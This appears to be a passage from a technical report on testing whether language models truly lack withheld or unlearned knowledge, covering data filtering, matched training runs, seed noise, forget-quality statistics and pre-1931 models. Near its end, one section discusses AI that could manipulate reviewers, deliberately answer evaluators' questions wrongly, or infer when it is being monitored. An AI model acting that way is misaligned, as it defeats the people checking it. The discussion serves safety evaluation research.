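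Influence functions are less dependable for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten Wikipedia sentences that one such method ranked most influential for each fact. Only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. The method may have missed the relevant sentences, or the models may rely more on how often a name appears than on statements about it.

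A model can derive much more than grammar. Levine and colleagues describe a model trained on text from before 1931 that wrote short computer programs, and no filter for statements about computing would have prevented that.

### Tightening the filter

If a restricted model answers correctly because copies of a fact were left in its training data, a stricter filter should eliminate those correct answers. Oji, Braun and colleagues used this idea to separate several routes to a correct answer in one experiment, reported in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They used filters of varying strictness to remove 500 facts from the Persian text, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. They then tested the models in Persian with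 five options per question, so chance was 20%. The wrong options were chosen to be close to the right one.

| Persian training text | Share of Persian text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| No sentence that mentions the subject (Einstein) | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No sentence that mentions both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Random sentences removed, all subjects and answers kept | 7.8% | 47.2% |
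| Everything | 0% | 46.6% |

Removing random text did not lower scores, so the lower scores come from the missing facts rather than the smaller training set. Removing the sentences with both subject and answer lowered scores by 6.6 percentage points. Removing the remaining sentences about the subject lowered them by another 7.6. The researchers suspect that the model had been connecting facts across neighbouring sentences, as when one sentence introduces Einstein and the next mentions Princeton.

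The model trained with the strictest filter scored 6.4 points above the model trained with no Persian. Either leftover Persian text or facts carried over from English could explain the gap. To separate the two, the researchers checked whether each model answered the same questions correctly in English, since a fact the model doesn't know in English can't have carried over from English.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian on facts it gets wrong in English | On facts it gets right in English |
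|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 27.5% |
| No sentence that mentions the subject | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| No sentence that mentions both subject and answer | 30.1% | 48.9% |

On facts the model got wrong in English, the strictest filter brought accuracy down to the level of the model with no Persian, so little direct evidence seems to have remained. Under the weaker filter, accuracy was about six points higher, which suggests leakage. On facts the model got right in English, even the strictly filtered model did much better than the one with no Persian, probably because of its English training.

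Oji and colleagues also measured how much cues help by replacing the difficult wrong options with random ones. The strictly filtered model's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.4%, although it had no additional knowledge. It could now answer correctly by matching a Persian name to an Iranian city, because the random options seldom included another Iranian city. Some cues probably help even with the difficult options, and a model that reads Persian can use them better than one that doesn't. The true floor may therefore be a little above 26%.

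A falling score does not always mean leakage. Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that mention both halves of a fact from one stretch of training. Accuracy on the facts the model would have learned there stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either half suppressed the learning completely, but it removed 17% to 44% of the documents. A filter this broad removes both leftover statements of the fact and much of the evidence from which a model might infer it. The experimenter therefore needs something like the English test, which separates the facts that one route could explain from the rest.

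If the score holds steady as the filter gets stricter, leakage becomes a less plausible explanation, and cues or derivation more plausible ones. But a word list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* may miss discussions in everyday language however strict the filter is.

### Looking at individual questions

Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment with facts shows how average scores can hide a mixture of outcomes. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported the facts the first model had learned. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which suggests that the filter had little effect.

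The effect was larger on individual facts. The full model answered about 660 of them correctly, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. The average fell so little because the filtered model must also have answered roughly 160 facts correctly that the full model had missed. One likely reason is that deleting text about a name makes a model less likely to choose it as a wrong answer, such as Warsaw for the capital of the Czech Republic. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of the other changes.

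That leaves about 400 facts that the filtered model still answered correctly. Some may have leaked into the training data, because the filter worked on single sentences and kept many mentions of very common names such as France. The model may also default to common answers, which will be right for some facts. An evaluator can check for this by listing the correct answers. If most of them are the same few countries, the model is probably guessing.

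Sorting questions by whether anyone could work out the answer also helps. A model that knows general chemistry may be able to derive which of two reactions is faster, but not the batch number of a reagent or the name of the technician who ordered it. If a restricted model answers only the derivable questions, inference is a good explanation, but if it also gives the batch number, the text almost certainly leaked.

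The earlier formula for updating a probability shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a document has a 2% chance of having leaked, and a model trained on it would answer a question about it correctly 30% of the time.

| Question | Chance of a right answer without the document | Chance that the document leaked after one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four reactions is fastest? | 25% | 2.4% |
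| What is the four-digit batch number? | 0.01% | 98% |

A wrong answer about the batch number is much weaker evidence than a correct one, because a model may learn a document's main point and forget the numbers. The evaluator should therefore first check that the exposed twin can answer such questions. The details must also be arbitrary, because a model may easily guess a surname from the country or a birth year from the events in a person's life.

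### Subtracting what was predictable

Checking every question by hand is slow, and retraining a model without each document is usually too expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that needs only the finished model. They divide a training passage into an opening *p* and an ending *s*. The passage counts as memorized if

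$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the ending after the correct opening. The second requires the ending to be much more likely after that opening than after others. To estimate *P*(*s*), the researchers put 5,000 random openings from the training data in front of the ending and average its probability across them.

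For example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". If "John Doe" has a probability of 0.02 after this opening and an average of 0.01 after random openings, the ratio is only 2, and the model has probably learned that John Doe is a common placeholder. If a rare name has a probability of 0.02 after this opening and an average of 0.00001 after random ones, the ratio is 2,000, and the model has probably linked that name to this passage. These probabilities are invented, but the researchers use the same calculation.

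To check the measure, they trained a small model on Wikipedia text and retrained it 50 times, each time without a different passage. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the true effect of including the passage, so it is useful for ranking passages but can't replace retraining. They then applied the ratio to two existing model families, Llama and OPT. In the largest of these models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that an ordinary test would classify as memorized simply had common endings. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, the figure was around 40%.

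The result depends on the value of *n*, which the researchers choose separately for each model by averaging the ratio over passages known to be easy to predict. The method also needs typical openings from the training data, and the researchers have not extended it to models fine-tuned into assistants.

The measure is also limited for claims of absence because it subtracts how common the ending is in general, not how easily someone could infer it from the opening. "Paris" is far more likely after "The capital of France is" than after a random opening, so the ratio may be high even though deleting any one document that states the fact would change nothing. A reference model never trained on the text avoids this problem. If no such model exists, an evaluator can use an unrelated model that is unlikely to have seen the text, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL.

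### Whether the never-trained model is the right target

Suppose all these checks indicate that the restricted model inferred its correct answer. The withheld data were absent from its training, and any other model trained without them would also answer correctly. Whether this counts as success depends on why the developer withheld the data.

People concerned with privacy or attribution can usually accept this baseline. They want to know whether a particular person's record or author's work influenced the model, and a model never trained on that data shows what the answer would have been without it. Tiwari and colleagues argue that common personal details are not unique enough for a meaningful privacy violation, and that generic boilerplate should not count as copyright infringement. On this view, a model that correctly guesses that someone called John Smith lives in London has revealed nothing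 from his file.

Deleting a person's data may not keep latent information about them private. For example, a model might still infer from other people's posts that the person is ill. Deletion may satisfy people who want control over their data, but not those who want the information itself to stay private.

If a model must lack a capability, a correct answer is a failure whether the model read it in training or inferred it. An inferred step helps a person trying to grow a pathogen as much as one the model read. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from their retrained models that even perfect unlearning may not stop a model from producing something harmful.

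The two aims can lead to opposite verdicts on the same models. Suppose three models take a four-option test on a withheld subject:

| Model | Score | Verdict if the aim is to remove the data's influence | Verdict if the aim is to remove the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained reference | 40% | The standard to match | Fails, unless cues explain the score |
| Unlearned model A | 40% | Passes on this test | Fails, unless cues explain the score |
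| Unlearned model B | 25% | Fails, because it differs from the reference | Passes, if the knowledge doesn't return with stronger elicitation |

Whether the never-trained standard is defensible for dangerous subjects depends on how difficult the answers are to infer for the people who might misuse them. A defender could argue that if a model can derive an answer from ordinary textbooks, a competent student can too, so withholding the specialist papers has achieved all it can. But most people are not competent students of virology, and a model can do the derivation for them in seconds. An evaluator can measure the difficulty by giving the same questions and permitted sources to people with different levels of training.

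A developer should therefore choose the target before running the comparison. If the aim is to remove the capability and the score stays above the floor after careful filtering, the developer can withhold the material from which the model infers the answers, but this also removes useful knowledge. The developer can instead suppress the answers, but further training may bring them back.

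## Training noise, cost and substitutes for retraining

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the text are random. A number called the seed usually controls both. The formula for Δ therefore averages over repeated runs. Training one exposed twin and one restricted model gives only one sample for each average.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of data order and initial weights separately, training five 300-million-parameter models for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Changing either one alone produces most of the variation, so fixing the other does little to make two runs alike. An experiment can also easily vary fewer sources of noise than intended. In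 *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed setting changed the initial weights but not the data order, so the reported spread is a lower bound.

Noise between training runs matters more for some tests than for others. Averages over many tests are fairly steady. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between runs that are mostly under 0.6 points for models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. Scores on single tests can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. Large effects are more likely than small ones to survive a change of seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training stage changed a 3-billion-parameter model's grammar score by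 between −0.3 and +0.9 points depending on the seed, while its large gains on two other tests held in all three runs.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which has ten runs at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable "with some exceptions". An experimenter with only one pair of runs can't tell whether either is an outlier.

### Variation between questions and variation between runs

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The usual error bar for a test of that length, ±3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of questions. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation from question choice is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 between the runs. Before running this check, they had built five more training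 sets to fix an apparent accuracy problem.

The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Some of its apparent loss of ability may therefore be a failure to follow instructions, which an evaluator could mistake for missing knowledge.

Here is an invented comparison on 1,000 questions:

| Run | Exposed twin | Restricted model |
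|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 40% |
| 2 | 39% | 44% |
| 3 | 44% | 36% |
| Average | 43% | 40% |

In the first run alone, the gap is 6 points. The standard error from the choice of questions is 2.2 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors and looks significant (p is about 0.007). Averaged over three runs, the gap is only 3 points. The scores have standard deviations of 3.6 and 4.0 points between runs, so the standard error of the gap is √(3.6²/3 + 4.0²/3), or 3.1 points. The average gap is therefore about one standard error, and with so few runs it would have to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant.

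The two kinds of error combine roughly as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{q^2 + \frac{2\tau^2}{n}}$$

where *q* is the standard error from the questions, τ is the standard deviation between runs, and *n* is the number of runs of each model. For one pair, with *q* at 2.2 and τ at 3.8, the standard error is 5.8 points. Even an unlimited supply of questions would only reduce it to 5.4. With several runs, an experimenter can instead use the Multi-Bootstrap from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which repeatedly resamples the runs and the questions together and records how much the gap moves.

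Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many runs of each model are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference *D* at the 5% level:

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\tau}{D}\right)^2$$

With their τ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each model, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. They did not have the resources for either number of runs.

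The same reasoning applies to *Deep Ignorance*, which had only one unfiltered run. The spread of its four filtered models' multiple-choice scores suggests a τ of about 1.4 points. If the unfiltered model varies as much, the standard error of the 7.6-point gap rises from 2.3 to about 2.8 points. The gap would still be about 2.7 standard errors, but four runs with slightly different filters give only a rough estimate of τ.

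A developer who cannot afford to repeat whole training runs can repeat the last part of one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model 90% of the way through training and finished it three times, each time on different text. Across the three finished models, the average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the score on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers varying the seed too expensive for large models and describes ways to measure the fluctuation between copies of a model saved during one run. Neither method captures differences that arise early in training, so both can underestimate the noise.

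### From 400 models to two

Zhang and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over their 400 models. If one model's accuracy on a document has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.41*s*. The standard error falls to 0.12*s* when the average of 100 models that saw the document is compared with the average of 300 that didn't. To check that 400 models were enough, they split the models into separate groups of 6 to 192 and compared how the groups ranked the documents. The rankings already agreed closely with 96 models per group.

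This design measures a document's effect on models trained on a random quarter of the collection. If the document has one near-copy, that copy is missing from three quarters of the models trained without the document. The measured effect will therefore usually be larger than the effect of deleting the document from the full collection.

Two models can be enough to estimate counterfactual memorization. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits a set of fine-tuning records into halves and trains one model on each half in the same way. Each model serves as the reference for the records that only the other was trained on. The estimate for a sensitive detail, such as a phone number, is its average log probability per token under the model trained on it minus the same average under the reference. *TRAP* proves that this estimate is unbiased when each record has an even chance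 of being in the training set. An estimate from a single pair of models is still noisy, because it depends on one random split and two training runs.

The probability a model gives to a single answer can vary widely with the training seed. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked three models, trained with different seeds and never shown the facts, about the profession of an invented author's father. The models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. An experimenter who used only the third model as a reference could mistake another model's ordinary guess for memory.

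Unlike an ordinary pair, complementary halves correct for one model being better at everything. Its greater ability raises the gap on its own half and lowers the gap on the other half, so the effect cancels in the average. But each model learns half of the records, so the design can measure what individual records add but can't support a claim that a model lacks the whole subject.

### Smaller models

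Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about 1% of the computation, so a developer could train about 50 pairs of small models with the computation for one full-size run. The developer can measure the gap at several sizes and extend the trend to the full-size model.

Suppose the gap is 4 points at 100 million parameters, 7 at 300 million and 10 at a billion. A straight line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts a gap of 16 points at 10 billion. If each measured gap has a standard error of 3 points, the prediction has a standard error of about 6.6 points, even if the true trend is straight.

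The gap between the twins and the restricted models may not change linearly with model size. Larger twins retain rarer facts, which widens the gap, while larger restricted models may infer more of the missing answers, which narrows it. In their review of earlier work, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe memorization as only partly predictable from smaller models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as model size increased, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Experiments on small models can therefore support firm claims about models of that size, but only a forecast for a large one.

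### Invented facts and cheap references

Fine-tuning a finished model on invented facts is another way to save money. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. When GPT-4 chose the details itself, it mostly produced authors who were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in their titles, so the researchers supplied randomly chosen birthplaces, genres and title words to make the answers harder to guess. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on all 200 authors raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and fine-tuning a reference model without them takes only two graphics cards.

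*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 1,000 invented actors and directors in five languages, with 20,000 questions. One version removes whole people and the other removes single facts, such as an address. It also kept some people out of every model's training. On a text-overlap scale of 0 to 100, the 1-billion-parameter reference model scored 29.2 on the removed people and 28.6 on those no model was trained on, so the removed people were about as unfamiliar to it as people it had never seen. A model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.1 on the removed people, far below the reference model.

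References that take little compute do not always isolate the knowledge being tested. The same reference scored 34.3% on MMLU, while the model fine-tuned on everyone scored 27.7%, barely above chance, so the two evidently differed in more than their knowledge of invented actors. The 3-billion-parameter pair, however, had almost equal MMLU scores.

### Forget quality, step by step

TOFU's test of whether unlearning worked, called *forget quality*, compares the unlearned model with the reference as follows:

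1. For each question about a removed author, take a paraphrase of the correct answer and five similar but wrong answers.
2. Compute the model's probability for each answer, adjusted for length so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
3. Divide the average for the wrong answers by the value for the right one. The result is the *truth ratio*. It is low if the model favours the right answer and near 1 if it has no preference.
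4. Repeat this for every question with both models, which gives two lists of truth ratios.
5. For every possible value, find the share of each list at or below it. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
6. Convert the statistic to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. The p-value is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

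Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly because two models that never saw the data may give quite different raw probabilities. They ruled out a more thorough approach from a 2023 competition because it required more than 500 copies of the model.

A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, but *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats a value of at least 0.05 as showing that the unlearned model closely follows the reference. The size of the difference the test can miss depends on the number of questions. The table uses the standard approximation for the p-value, and its last column assumes that the unlearned model matches the reference exactly on every fact it has lost.

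| Authors removed | Questions | p-value if the largest difference is 0.2 | Facts the model could still know and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 12 (30%) |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 27 (14%) |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 38 (10%) |

A difference that passes the test easily with 40 questions fails it badly with 200. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes forget quality as a measure of how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, and reports that every method it compared did worse when the forget set grew fivefold.

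The wording of the test answers also affects the score. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn two authors, which raised the base-10 logarithm of the p-value from −20.73 to −5.03. This is still a fail, but it looks like a big improvement. However, the test used paraphrased answers, and the score was far worse with the original ones. The model could still recite those word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

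A low p-value can also mislead. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) points out that a model can fail such a test because of harmless side effects of the unlearning method, and proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) applied a standard test to image-retrieval models retrained without certain people. The threshold should have given a 5% chance of even one false alarm, but 137 of 1,880 combinations of model and person exceeded it. The unlearned model exceeded it 220 times, and without the retrained models for comparison, all of these results would have looked like evidence of memory.

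To show that two models are alike, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which tries to reject the assumption that they differ by more than a stated margin. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses a margin of ±5 points. If the measured difference is 1 point with a standard error of 2, its 90% interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, which is inside the margin. With a standard error of 3, the interval reaches 5.9 and the test doesn't show equivalence. An experiment therefore can't pass just because it is noisy. The paper bases its margin on the variation between seeds, but the amount of leftover knowledge that would do harm would be a better guide.

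### An audit of 398 unlearned models

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 publicly released models that had unlearned TOFU authors by eight methods. They asked questions that pointed to a removed author without naming them, and kept only those where the model didn't give the name. They used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model's internal activity was leading towards, and counted the name as accessible if part of it was among the top ten candidates at any layer they examined. They scaled the results so that the never-trained reference scored 0 and the original model scored 1.

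Of the 398 models, 85% were above the reference, and the median was 0.69. Testing 398 models at the 5% level would make about 20 look significant by chance even if none retained anything. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and requiring the first to be below 0.05/398, the second below 0.05/397, and so on until one fails. After the correction, 73% of the models were still significantly above the reference. Results differed widely by method, with a median of 0 for NPO and 1 for one method that trains models to say "I don't know".

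Holm's correction accounts for the number of tests but not for noise in the reference. All the models were compared with the same reference run, so if that run was unusual, every result would shift in the same direction. Training a few more references would take little compute here and would show how large that shift could be.

The researchers then retrained selected models on some of the removed authors and tested them on others. Models with more accessible names showed more excess recovery (a rank correlation of +0.35) and needed fewer training steps to recover (−0.70). An audit score based on words from the answers as well as names did better, with a correlation of +0.71 within methods. But the correlation with recovery was only +0.18 among models that had passed a loose forget-quality threshold of 0.01, which are the models an auditor most needs to be warned about.

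The audit did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. It also stopped working as a training target. When the researchers trained models to lower their audit scores, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. A developer who reports a good audit score should therefore say whether the audit influenced the training.

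### Doing without a retrained model

Influence functions avoid retraining, but Zhang and colleagues cite work that found them computationally demanding and fragile for neural networks. A related approach predicts a model's answers from which items are in its training set, but fitting the predictor for CIFAR-10 alone required training 300,000 models. Broad patterns of influence are more dependable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that, after excluding one anomalous run, the kinds of text that contributed most at each stage were similar across seeds. Such estimates can suggest which documents to withhold in a real experiment, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a model lacks knowledge of a subject, because removing a whole subject is a much larger change than the calculation assumes.

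Other measures, like the ratio that Tiwari and colleagues proposed, need only the finished model. One such measure, *exposure*, is based on how the true detail ranks among decoys. If a real phone number ranks first among 64 candidates, its exposure is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. If it ranks eighth, its exposure is 3 bits. Exposure works well for arbitrary details but badly for guessable ones.

*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's average next-word predictions shift when the forget set is added to retained text. The paper proves that this shift limits how accurately anyone could tell from a predicted word whether the forget set was included. At 0.01 bits, accuracy is at most about 56%. Both sets of predictions come from the unlearned model, so a small shift shows that this model treats text with and without the forget set alike, but not that it behaves like a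 model that never saw the forget set. Because the measure averages over many words, it can also miss a single dangerous fact that the model retains.

### Whether fine-tuned facts stand in for pretrained ones

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU's fictitious authors to resemble a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, which is a reasonable way to represent privacy requests. TOFU trains a model on each answer five times in one wording, shortly before unlearning starts. A subject such as virology is different, because pretraining data presents it in thousands of wordings and connects it to the rest of biology.

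The training recipe also affects how firmly the facts are stored. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models memorize more with small datasets and high learning rates. Memorization also kept rising until training had run about ten times as long as it took to reach the best score on new text. A developer could therefore make invented facts easier to remove by stopping training sooner.

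The relearning experiments by Deeb and Roger and by Chen and colleagues gave mixed evidence on whether facts learned in fine-tuning are easy to remove. If a method passes a test on invented facts, that is therefore only weak evidence that it works on facts learned in pretraining, though failing the test is good reason to distrust it. Planting the facts during pretraining, as in *Hubble*, matches pretrained knowledge more closely but requires at least one full pretraining run.

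### Matching the budget to the claim

The guide below follows from the designs above. Each claim applies only to the stated questions and elicitation methods.

| What the developer can afford | Design | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Several elicitation methods, exposure, an internal audit | These methods did not reveal the knowledge |
| Fine-tuning | Invented facts, with at least three never-trained references | The unlearning method removes, or fails to remove, facts taught in this way |
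| Hundreds of small models | Random subsets of the training data | Particular documents made a measurable difference to models of this size |
| Dozens of small models | Several pairs at each of three or more sizes | Withholding the data lowers scores at these sizes, with a forecast for larger models |
| One full-size pair | The pair, plus repeated small pairs to estimate the noise | The data made a difference at full size, if the gap is several times the combined error |
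| Several full-size pairs | At least three runs of each model and an equivalence test | The average effect at full size lies within a stated range |

A developer who has already trained a restricted model and can pay for one more full-size run should usually train the exposed twin rather than repeat the restricted run. Only the twin can show that the test detects the knowledge in a model of that size. A repeat would help measure training noise, but pairs of small models can give a rough estimate of that.

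## Withholding a subject that runs through most of the text

Virology and medicine each make up a small part of a training set, so a developer can remove either one and keep most of the text. Some proposals are for AI that lacks knowledge of human beings or of itself, and these subjects are much harder to separate out.

### Why build an AI that knows little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked AI safety researchers to put more work into systems that do not model humans. Their first reason is that people could check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose a very capable AI designs a transit system and people review the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about people, a design that impresses reviewers may be good or may only match what they tend to approve. An AI that knows little about people is less able to produce a design that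 merely looks good, so the reviewers' approval is better evidence that the design is good. Similarly, an exam score is better evidence of understanding if the student studied the subject rather than past papers.

Their second reason is that software has bugs. If an AI pursues the wrong goal by mistake, for example because a programmer got the sign of the goal wrong, it can do more damage if it knows in detail what people value. It could also manipulate people more easily. Even if an AI correctly cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry, more speculatively, that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict goal-directed people might come to contain a goal-directed process of its own.

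Garrabrant later put more weight on oversight. People may learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI is modeling people to help them or to manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, and that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. Critics add that avoiding human models rules out human feedback on how a system reasons, and that this feedback might prevent more harm than ignorance of people would. Without it, a system might learn to reason in ways nobody can follow. A very capable system might also start studying people once it had a reason to, so its ignorance might not last.

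A developer who accepts the proposal still has to show that the AI lacks the knowledge. Failed tests are especially weak evidence here, because an AI that understood people well enough to manipulate its evaluators could also answer their questions incorrectly on purpose.

The case for withholding text about AI is narrower. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) suggests that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching.

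### Why no twin is otherwise identical

People write nearly all text for other people. Suppose 95% of a trillion-token training set reveals something about human beings. Matching the twin's training would then require training the restricted model on the remaining 50 billion tokens twenty times. The developer can't fill the gap with unrelated text, because hardly any exists. The remaining proofs, code and tables of measurements also differ from ordinary prose in vocabulary and sentence structure, so Δ would include the loss of everyday English. Filtering individual tokens doesn't avoid this, since the filter would have to remove "she", "promised" and "wants" as well as people's names.

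The test would also stop working, because a model that never learned everyday English can't read a question about why people blush. A wrong answer would be weak evidence of what it knows about people. An open-book test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would reveal this problem but not solve it. Fine-tuning the model as an assistant would make it easier to question, but each sample conversation would show it what people ask for and how they like to be answered.

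We know of no published experiment that trains matched language models with and without text about people and then tests what they know about people. The closest experiments withhold everything written after a certain date. They are similar because the recent past, like people, affects almost every subject.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie's Hugging Face page lists both models, so other researchers can test them.

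This model was trained on a different collection, not on talkie's texts with later ones added, so it is not an exposed twin in the earlier sense. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing one training collection with another.

The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Dropping the questions that were anachronistic for a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The rest of the gap came from questions that the cutoff should not have affected, so comparing the models on the full test would have greatly overstated the effect of withholding modern knowledge.

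Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The restricted model's training texts were therefore less accurately transcribed as well as older.

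The style of the questions can also affect the scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, rewrote questions about everyday activities in the prose of the 1800s. Their model's accuracy rose from about 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Rewriting made no significant difference to talkie's accuracy, so style may explain less of its gap.

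Scoring by probability is particularly sensitive to style. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. When it scored models by the probability they gave to authentic answers, talkie's base model led every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on long answers because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic wording. In another set of the study's results, talkie's base model scored 20.3 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. An evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about which model knows more, depending on the scoring method.

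Talkie's filter also missed some later text. When asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he signed, talkie gave the names of Franklin Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, although it dated two of the laws to 1935 instead of 1933. A reader in 1930 might have guessed that the governor of New York would become president, but hardly the titles of the laws. The model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

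Fine-tuning could also have introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But the later stages used Claude models as judge and conversation partner, which may have brought in modern expectations of how an assistant should behave. The judged stage raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

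The programming test shows what a model can do with a subject that did not exist when its texts were written. Levine and colleagues put a few random Python functions in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. When the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the prompt supplied nearly all the Python.

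### How later text gets into an old library

Luo and colleagues took more precautions against leakage. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the texts, and built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone. In the fine-tuning data, answers could use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to match these answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. A version of TypewriterLM then wrote questions for nearly 288,000 more answers.

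To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. They counted an answer if it added something correct to the question's description of the event.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
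| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is hard to interpret without the one before it. TimeCapsuleLLM revealed no later events, but it also recalled only about two of the 394 earlier ones, so the test could hardly have detected leakage. The score for later events is 1.7% of the score for earlier ones in talkie and 3.0% in TypewriterLM, which reverses their order in the last column. But these percentages rest on about nine and seven answers respectively, some of which may be guesses, so the test doesn't establish which model leaks more.

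Fine-tuning greatly changed the test's sensitivity. Before fine-tuning, talkie recalled only 8.8% of the earlier events and 0.3% of the later ones, so an auditor who tested only the base model could easily have concluded that almost nothing had leaked.

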